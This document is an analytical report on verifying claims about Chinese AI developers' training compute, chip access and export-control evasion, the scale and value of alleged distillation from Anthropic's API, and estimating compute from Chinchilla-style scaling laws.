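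## Checking whether the developer had the chips and power

Pretraining Kimi K3 in 90 days would have taken the equivalent of 3,000 to 8,100 H100s, and an investigator could not tell from the dates alone whether Moonshot had that many. To test a claim like this, the investigator applies the hardware count to every chip the developer could have used, which gives the most compute it could have had.

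At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. The calculation is easy, but outsiders have to infer the number of chips from sales, spending or the buildings that house them.

### Sales and spending

Chip makers do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers, with 90% confidence intervals where possible. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses comments from the company's earnings reports to divide its revenue among chip types, then divides each type's revenue by an estimated price. The price estimates are a weak point. After Epoch AI corrected an error that had set them too high, its model estimated more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up close to the original estimate.

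In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. These figures imply that China has roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could do 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is more than 180 times the highest estimate for K3, so a national total is far too lenient a test for one company's training run.

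Figures for single companies are harder to get. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but most leading developers do not own the chips they use. Another Epoch AI dataset estimates how much compute developers use, with 90% credible intervals, but it lists only five developers, none of them Chinese.

A developer's spending also gives a rough estimate of how many chips it had. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. At $2 per H100-hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the whole quarter. Nesov assumed a price of $3.30 per hour for a GB300, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At that price, the same money would rent the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s. Both figures are well above the real limit for a single training run, because the money also paid for serving customers.

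### Satellite images and power

Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. An outsider who knows a data centre's power draw can therefore estimate how many chips it holds.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this approach to a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the site's power partly from the cooling equipment in satellite images. To judge when each building started operating, Epoch AI looked for signs such as water vapour above the cooling towers and spinning fans, which leave coloured streaks in the images. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it.

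| Date of estimate | Buildings operating | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 megawatts | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 megawatts | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 megawatts | 81,000 |

An investigator who used the August figure to test a claim about a model released in July would overstate the available capacity by a factor of two. Assuming the wrong type of chip is an equally easy mistake. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, 170 megawatts would power about 131,000 H100s, 60% more than Epoch AI's estimate. The estimate is lower because Epoch AI believes the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which do less arithmetic per watt.

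Epoch AI gives no error range for Horinger. It assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding development zone. If all of them were in use, the estimate would rise by about a third.

Satellite images can also reveal errors in a company's account of its data centers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with their owners' announcements and found inconsistencies. But images can't show whose model the chips inside are training.

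Many chips are also in unmapped buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. A developer's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence of how many chips it can use.

### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

After DeepSeek released R1, some commentators claimed that the company had 50,000 H100s. Patel and colleagues estimated that it had access to about 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation, which includes slower models that Nvidia designed for China. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and wrote that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. If H20s made up the rest, the chips together had about half the computing power of 50,000 H100s, because an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

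| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20, including orders | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 |

V3's training used 2,048 H800s, about a fifth of the H800s in this estimate and 4% of all the chips. If DeepSeek had used all 10,000 H800s at the same efficiency, pretraining would have taken 11 days instead of 54. The total chip-hours would have been the same, and so would the cost at $2 per chip-hour.

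The size of the fleet therefore neither contradicts nor supports DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek and High-Flyer needed chips for research, trading and serving customers whether or not DeepSeek reported V3's hours honestly, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A very small fleet would have better supported DeepSeek's stated cost. With only 2,048 chips, ten times the stated pretraining hours would have taken about 18 months, so a tenfold understatement would have been hard to believe. With 20,000 H800s and H100s, the same work would have taken about 55 days. The larger fleet therefore removes this argument for the stated cost, but it is not evidence that the cost was understated.

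DeepSeek's total number of chips matters more for the separate claim that the whole company worked with only a couple of thousand. Patel and colleagues point out that the company promoted its access to tens of thousands of chips in its own job advertisements.

### The GB300 allegation

Michael Kratsios's July 2026 accusations against Moonshot covered hardware as well as distillation. He wrote that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to a reposted news story, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation at the time.

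Acquiring chips is different from using them remotely. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, explained that US law did not then restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. If Moonshot only rented the chips in Thailand, it may not have broken that law. Neither acquiring the chips nor renting them would prove that Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s.

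K3's training compute cannot settle the matter. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumed 35 trillion training tokens and estimated K3's pretraining at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the rule of 6 gives. Many kinds of chip could do that much work in 90 days:

| Chip | Number needed |
|---|---|
| GB300 | 3,100 |
| H100 or H800 | 7,800 |
| A100 | 25,000 |
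| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 27,000 |
| H20 | 52,000 |

The Huawei figure is Cunningham's and allows for failures, while the others assume 40% utilisation. The compute total doesn't rule out the 950DT for K3, but its release date does, because Cunningham expected it only in late 2026. Chip-hours would be better evidence of which chips were used. If Moonshot reported 6.7 million chip-hours for this amount of compute, that would point to GB300s or something about as fast, because H100s would have needed about 17 million.

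Physical records can identify chips directly. In November 2026 Bloomberg found a GB300 rack in Chinese loan filings for a site in Shanghai, and used a public warranty database to trace its serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports Gigabyte's reply that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer under an export licence. How the rack reached Shanghai remains unknown, and the report does not link it to Moonshot. The rack is good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but pretraining K3 on its 72 chips would take more than ten years.

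Other documents do name Moonshot. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing records for 32 servers with B300s, which are closely related to the GB300. Moonshot disputes the records and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. The records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked about them.

Even if the records are accurate, they do not support the July allegation. Moonshot signed the deal in August, after it had launched K3. The deal also covers only 256 chips, assuming the usual eight per server, which is about a twelfth of what K3 would have needed for a 90-day run. To show that Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s, an investigator would need evidence connecting particular chips to the run, such as a rental contract from early 2026 together with the provider's records of what ran on those chips.

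### Training on Huawei chips

"Trained on Huawei chips" can mean that a developer used the chips for all of the training or only the last stage. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify a stage in its statement.

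In a leaked transcript from July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for generating text, which depends heavily on memory speed. For training, he estimates that an Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips. On that basis, the 16,000 Huawei chips would match 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s and could do about 1.2 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

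That is around four times V3's pretraining compute, so the number of chips does not rule out pretraining a large model on them. But the transcript came three months after the V4 preview and does not establish what DeepSeek used earlier. Cunningham concludes that the chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training, but that the evidence does not show DeepSeek pretrained on Huawei hardware.

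The Chinese delivery company Meituan made a more specific claim, that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has about 48 billion active parameters, and Meituan reported more than 35 trillion training tokens, so training took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham estimates that this would take 1.7 million chip-days, or about a month on the whole cluster. The claim is feasible, but about 3,300 H100s could have done the same computation in 90 days.

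Memory was a better clue to the chip. Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes and that this was its main bottleneck. Huawei's 910C has 128 gigabytes and its 950 series has at least 112, so Cunningham ruled both out. The 64-gigabyte 910B fits, as might a comparable chip from another Chinese company. This identification relies on Meituan's description, but a company making up a story would also have had to make up technical problems that fit the chip.

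Few developers give even this much detail. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top open models. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer it found that disclosed using Ascend chips in its training documentation. Others may have used Ascends without disclosing it. However, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which is a reason to expect developers to prefer Nvidia.

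### Chips that the count misses

A ceiling based on the chips a developer owns is too low if the developer also rents chips. Moonshot had planned to spend $150 million on access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $3.30 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 5,200 GB300s for a year, enough to pretrain K3 in under two months. But Bloomberg calculated that the price in the disputed B300 records was about 350% above the US rate. At a similar mark-up, the money would rent only about 1,150 chips, and the run would take eight months.

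Moonshot dropped the deal after the US announced a rule on remote access on 16 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), the rule covers customers who obtain computing power from overseas data centres without receiving the chips. It may make rented capacity scarcer for future models, but it came too late to limit K3.

Smuggling adds chips that may not appear in customs records. Stan reports that SemiAnalysis estimates hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China. Even 100,000 H100s would be at least 12 times as many as Moonshot needed to pretrain K3 in 90 days.

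Developers can also spread a run over several sites, none of which looks large enough alone. This is slower because the chips have to exchange results over longer distances, but an investigator who counts only the largest site will set the ceiling too low. Counting every chip in a shared fleet sets the ceiling too high. DeepSeek's chips are in several places and High-Flyer uses them too, so a ceiling based on the whole fleet is higher than DeepSeek could have reached in practice.

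### Finding a hidden data centre

Whether a developer could have used a secret site depends partly on the site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody is hiding them. A site that size typically has a cluster of cooling towers beside a fairly small building, which looks unusual from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

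The 10-megawatt limit is based on one open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

A 90-day training run for K3 would need 3,000 to 8,100 H100s, which would draw about 4 to 11 megawatts. Most of that range is below the size at which satellites can reliably detect a site. A site at that limit, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, about three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

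Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce more than the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need, so a government might be able to keep such a site off the public grid.

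Tracing chips to their owners is of limited help. Investigators can identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to supply a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Neither paper gives an overall probability of finding a hidden site, so investigators have no measured figure to put into a likelihood ratio.

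Detection is easier when inspectors already know about a site and need to find out what its chips are doing. Chips training one model work in step, which leaves a pattern in their power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that an external power meter could detect this kind of training when an operator claimed to be running only finished models. Over a long run, the test caught most cases within a day, but someone has to install the meter first.

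## Checking claims of copying through an API

A cluster the size of DeepSeek-V3's could fine-tune K3 on billions of tokens in a few hours, so chips and time hardly limit distillation. Collecting the teacher model's answers can be harder. Customers reach most leading US models only through an API, the interface that lets their programs send requests to the provider. The provider limits how fast each account can receive text and charges for every token. An outsider can use those limits and prices to work out how much text a developer could have collected, and compare it with how much the alleged copying required.

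The check works only for closed models. The NSA, CISA and FBI list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, but OpenAI published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it on its own chips without sending OpenAI any requests.

### Rate limits and spending caps

The provider's rate limit gives one ceiling:

most teacher tokens = accounts × output tokens per minute × minutes

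Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three standard tiers, called Start, Build and Scale, which customers move through as they build up a history of use. On the Start tier, an account can receive 400,000 output tokens a minute from the Opus 4 models, or 17.3 billion in 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), these models cost $25 per million output tokens, so 30 days of output at that rate would cost $432,000.

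No Start account could run up that bill, because Anthropic also caps monthly spending. The table shows both limits for the Opus 4 models, counting only the cost of output:

| Tier | Output tokens per minute | Most in 30 days at that rate | Monthly spending cap | Tokens the cap buys | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 17.3 billion | $500 | 20 million | 50 minutes |
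| Build | 1 million | 43.2 billion | $1,000 | 40 million | 40 minutes |
| Scale | 2 million | 86.4 billion | $200,000 | 8 billion | 2.8 days |

The spending cap therefore limits an account long before the rate limit does. The same is true of Fable 5, which has lower rate limits and costs $50 per million output tokens. A Scale account can receive 800,000 output tokens a minute from it, and at that rate would reach the spending cap in three and a half days. Customers with custom contracts have no cap, so their main constraint is the bill.

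These are the limits from late 2026, and an investigator testing an older claim should use the ones that applied at the time. New accounts may start with lower limits, and Anthropic restricts how quickly an account's usage can grow. But Anthropic charges half price for requests sent in batches, so an account can buy twice as many tokens under the same spending cap.

A developer may also have paid much less than the list price, which is what an ordinary customer would have paid for the same text. The NSA, CISA and the FBI write that Chinese companies saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes accounts opened with stolen payment cards.

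Buying a whole pretraining corpus this way would not make sense even at a large discount. At list price, 15 trillion tokens would cost $375 million from Opus 4.8 or $750 million from Fable 5, which is 67 or 135 times V3's stated training budget. The Opus tokens would use up the monthly spending limit of 1,875 Scale accounts. A developer who wanted that much synthetic text could generate it with an open model instead. By the earlier estimate, generating 10 trillion tokens with gpt-oss-120b would take about $1.2 million of chip time.

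### What Anthropic has reported

Most of the public figures on extraction come from Anthropic, which counted exchanges in its own records. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) described a letter in which Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to Alibaba. In September Anthropic raised its figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million and gave new figures for four other companies.

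The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure runs to 5 June and the September figure to the end of July, which leaves at least 122 million exchanges for the eight weeks in between, or about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, so the two figures are barely compatible, as Alibaba would have had to average about three-quarters of its peak rate for eight weeks. Anthropic may instead have discovered later that some earlier traffic also came from Alibaba.

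For comparison, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's own human-feedback platforms in eleven months. Alibaba's reported total is slightly larger and took about three months.

### Turning exchanges into tokens

An exchange can be a one-line answer or one step of a long programming task, so we have to convert the number of exchanges into tokens before comparing it with a training set. The researcher Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations. That gave an estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together.

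Those totals can include the same text many times. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so a program that continues a conversation has to resend the earlier part each time. For example, a hypothetical coding session starts with a 5,000-token prompt and has 40 exchanges. In each exchange, the teacher writes 500 tokens, and the program then adds 500 tokens of results before its next request. The first request is 5,000 tokens long and the last is 44,000.

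The requests and replies total one million tokens, an average of 25,000 per exchange, which is the top of Lambert's range. But the finished transcript is 44,500 tokens long, and the teacher wrote only 20,000 of them. An investigator who counted all one million tokens as teacher text would overstate the amount by a factor of 50.

Other kinds of exchange contain much more of the teacher's writing. The samples in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data averaged 5,355 tokens, and a teacher could write that much in reply to a short question. The last column of the table is therefore based on a range of 500 to 5,000 tokens of teacher text per exchange.

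| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | All tokens, at Lambert's rate | Teacher's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.08–0.75 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–17 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5–65 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.2–2 billion |
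| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 14–144 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 76–755 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 12–115 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–17 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 6–61 billion |

Repeated text also makes a big difference to the cost. With Anthropic's discount for cached input, the invented session would cost about $1.24 at Opus prices, compared with $25 if Anthropic charged for all one million tokens as output. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.7 million at the first rate and about $94 million at the second.

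The same calculation shows whether the reported accounts could have handled the traffic. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly used more than 3,500 accounts, so each would have averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, which is less than one a minute and far below any rate limit. If the exchanges resembled the invented session, each account would have spent about $27 a day, or $800 over 30 days, which is within the Build tier's cap. An investigator who priced every token as output would get $536 a day, which would reach the cap in two days, and might wrongly conclude that Anthropic's figures were impossible.

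Passing this check adds little to Anthropic's credibility because the rate limits are so high. Even on the lowest tier, 3,500 accounts could receive 2 trillion Opus tokens a day without exceeding them. The reported peak, at 25,000 tokens per exchange, is only 75 billion tokens a day.

### What the exchanges were for

Many of the reported exchanges were not meant to be training examples. Zhipu allegedly sent Claude more than 3 million requests over ten days in June, but most were for cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and to build infrastructure for training models.

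Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Their request counts therefore partly measure how much customers used their products. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes the figures for individual companies less certain.

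The counts also miss some of the training data. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations would have looked like ordinary use when they took place. Anthropic also can't see what a company collected from OpenAI or Google. Its figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the teacher data a company had.

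Anthropic's September report also gives little support to the agencies' allegation about Fable and K3. The dates left enough time for fine-tuning on Fable's answers, but Anthropic says only one of the misuse cases it describes involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The only attempt to distil Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. In the ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic, the vast majority of requests went to Opus.

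This does not rule out that Moonshot copied Fable, since Anthropic presents its cases as notable examples, not a complete list. But Anthropic had the best records and a strong reason to mention such a case. If the agencies have evidence from another source, they should be able to give the dates and number of the exchanges.

### How much teacher data is enough

Post-training sets are small compared with pretraining corpora. In Interconnects, Lambert says the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and that a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says such sets have contained roughly a million prompts.

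A skilled team can teach a model a narrow skill with far fewer examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The researchers had picked the questions from about 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, and the base model already knew a lot of mathematics. The examples mostly taught it to use that knowledge by reasoning for longer.

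The table shows what the teacher's text for training sets of different sizes would cost at Opus's list price, ignoring the cost of the questions:

| Training set | Tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers of the average length in R1's data | 5.4 million | $134 |
| The size of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data | 4.3 billion | $108,000 |
| The size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data | 20 billion | $500,000 |
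| Ten times the size of Olmo 3's | 200 billion | $5 million |
| A pretraining corpus | 15 trillion | $375 million |

The smallest set would fit within one month's spending on a single Start account. Low volume is therefore rarely enough to refute an accusation of copying. For example, the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in the February report were few compared with a general post-training set, and Lambert thought they would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model. But they were 150 times the number of examples used for s1, so they could have mattered for one or two skills. By July, DeepSeek was allegedly sending more than 750,000 exchanges a day.

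A low number of exchanges can refute a broader claim. For example, 150,000 exchanges would be far too few for a model to have learned most of its knowledge from Claude. An accusation should therefore state which abilities the developer allegedly copied, because the amount of data required depends on the ability.

The larger campaigns clearly collected enough text. Even the low estimate of teacher text for Alibaba, 76 billion tokens, is nearly four times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The estimate for Moonshot, 12 to 115 billion tokens, is between slightly over half and almost six times the size of that set. Anthropic says it found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it does not say how many fewer.

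### Why more teacher data may not help

Having enough data does not guarantee that the student model benefits from it. In Interconnects, Lambert points out that training on a particular teacher's output sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons researchers struggle to predict. In his later post, he adds that teams building open datasets have had trouble using the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected teacher often works better. A count of exchanges with the best-known model may therefore be weak evidence of what the student learned.

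As Lambert notes, providers' APIs also don't give customers enough information for the original form of distillation. In that method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives "because" a 60% chance and "since" a 30% chance. A student trained on these probabilities learns how likely each word is, while a student trained on the text gets only the word the teacher chose.

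The benefit of training on another model's API responses is hard to predict with a scaling law. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) fits a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of tokens it learns from and the teacher's loss. In the paper's experiments, distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data, which was higher for larger students, and a teacher could be too strong for its student. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token during pretraining, so the formula can't predict how much 151 million text-only exchanges from an API would improve Alibaba's models.

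The kind of text also matters. Leading models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but providers now usually show customers only a summary. Lambert thinks data without the full reasoning would be very hard to train on. A million exchanges with full reasoning could be more useful to a developer than tens of millions without it. Anthropic says Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all obtained some of Claude's reasoning, but its totals do not separate those exchanges from the rest.

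### Is distillation the "critical core"?

NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies distilled US models, and that distillation is "not a supplement" to these companies' model development "but the critical core of it". They infer the second claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, that the companies' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

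If "core" refers to the amount of training, the claim is wrong. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, while these companies pretrain on trillions of tokens. Even counting all the repeated text, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges come to at most 575 billion tokens, less than 4% of the 15.5 trillion used to pretrain Kimi K2. Fine-tuning K3 on 20 billion tokens would take about 0.1% of the compute needed to pretrain it.

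The agencies could instead mean that the models would be much worse without the teachers' data. The volumes do not rule this out, because small amounts of data can have large effects in post-training. The companies also probably valued the data highly. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese companies of distillation, and some of them kept going for months while it banned their accounts. According to its February report, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

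Another US company, OpenAI, has made accusations similar to Anthropic's. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, but their claims are specific enough that those companies could rebut them with their own records.

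Zhipu allegedly also had Claude score training data, write tasks and judge other models' outputs, and Xiaomi allegedly had it rebuild the software environments in which its models could practise. An estimate that counts only the example answers a student model trained on would leave out this help.

The main counterargument is about reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts at a problem, so a teacher's answers are of little use. Lambert similarly notes in Interconnects that generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another company's model can't do it for the student.

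Moonshot's 51.2 million sandboxes for K3 fit this account because they suggest that the company ran a very large programme of its own. Lambert writes in a later post that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of a long process for a model like K3. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, and he thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3.

Millidge's best evidence is R1-Zero, which proves that a developer can produce a reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone. It is weaker evidence that teacher models are unimportant, because V3's pretraining data already contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek still chose to use example data for R1 itself. Millidge acknowledges that R1-Zero was less efficient to train and behaved oddly.

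Both sceptics also have a stake in the question. Zyphra distils from other companies' models, as Millidge says openly, and Lambert has built open models with large amounts of synthetic data. That experience helps them judge what the data is good for, but it also gives them a reason to defend the practice. Lambert's first article is now partly out of date, because the volumes it relied on have since grown enormously.

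The scale of the campaigns barely helps settle whether distillation is essential or only convenient, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Companies that needed distillation would collect as much data as they could, but those that only found it convenient would also collect a lot because, as Millidge points out, getting answers from a model is vastly cheaper than paying human experts to write them.

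Training the same base model with and without the teacher's data would be a much better test. The companies could run that experiment, but outsiders don't have the data. Another test would be to see how much a company's progress slows when it loses access to the teacher. The agencies' claim implies that progress would slow sharply, while Millidge predicts that it would not suffer much. So far there has been no complete loss of access to study. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

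## Working back from a model's performance to its training compute

Distillation also complicates estimates of training compute based on a model's performance. Customers can test a closed model even when its developer hides the size, data and hardware. More compute usually makes a model better, so an outsider can try to estimate how much compute a model of a given quality needed. This method produces a figure for almost any model, but the figure can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

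### Solving a scaling law for compute

The best-known formula for this comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the results to a scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scale can't remove, and the other two terms are the reducible loss. Researchers often call this formula the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model in the paper.

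Many combinations of N and D use the same compute, C = 6ND, so the investigator has to assume that the developer chose the best one. Suppose a developer adds 1% to the parameters and removes 1% of the tokens, which leaves compute unchanged. The parameter term falls by about a per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about b per cent of itself. At the best combination, these two changes cancel out:

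a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Together with C = 6ND, this means that N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting either back into its own term gives the same power of compute, so the whole reducible loss follows one curve, where K is a constant that depends on A, B, a and b:

loss − E = K × (C/6)^(−ab/(a+b))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the exponent is −0.155, so ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 30%. Solving for compute turns the small exponent into a large one:

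C = 6 × (K ÷ (loss − E))^((a+b)/ab)

The new exponent is about 6.5, so a 1% error in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 6.5% in the compute estimate. An error in the floor matters as much as an equal error in the measured loss, because the estimate depends only on the difference between them.

### Two fits to the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the losses of 240 of the models from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. Their constants were noticeably different:

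| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | K | Exponent of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 814 | −0.155 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1,968 | −0.178 |

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that they had averaged the errors across models instead of adding them up, which made their software stop before it had found the best constants. The averaging also made their confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

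For a model with a loss of 1.89, the two fits give very different answers:

| Measured loss | Compute by the original fit (FLOP) | Compute by the refit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.91 | 7.4 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.89 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.87 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

The original fit implies that the model has about 60 billion parameters and trained on 3.8 trillion tokens. The refit implies about 660 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, which takes 31 times as much compute. Measuring the loss 0.02 too high or too low changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.9 or 2.0, respectively, under the original fit, and by 3.9 or 6.1 under the refit. The refit is more sensitive because its floor is only 0.07 below the measured loss.

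The refit describes the data better, but its floor has a standard error of 0.03. Raising the floor by that much multiplies the estimate by 20, and lowering it by the same amount divides the estimate by 7. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a different floor would normally come with changes in the other constants that partly offset it. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded their constants to two or three figures in the body of the paper, and using the rounded E, a and b raises the estimate at 1.89 by 40%.

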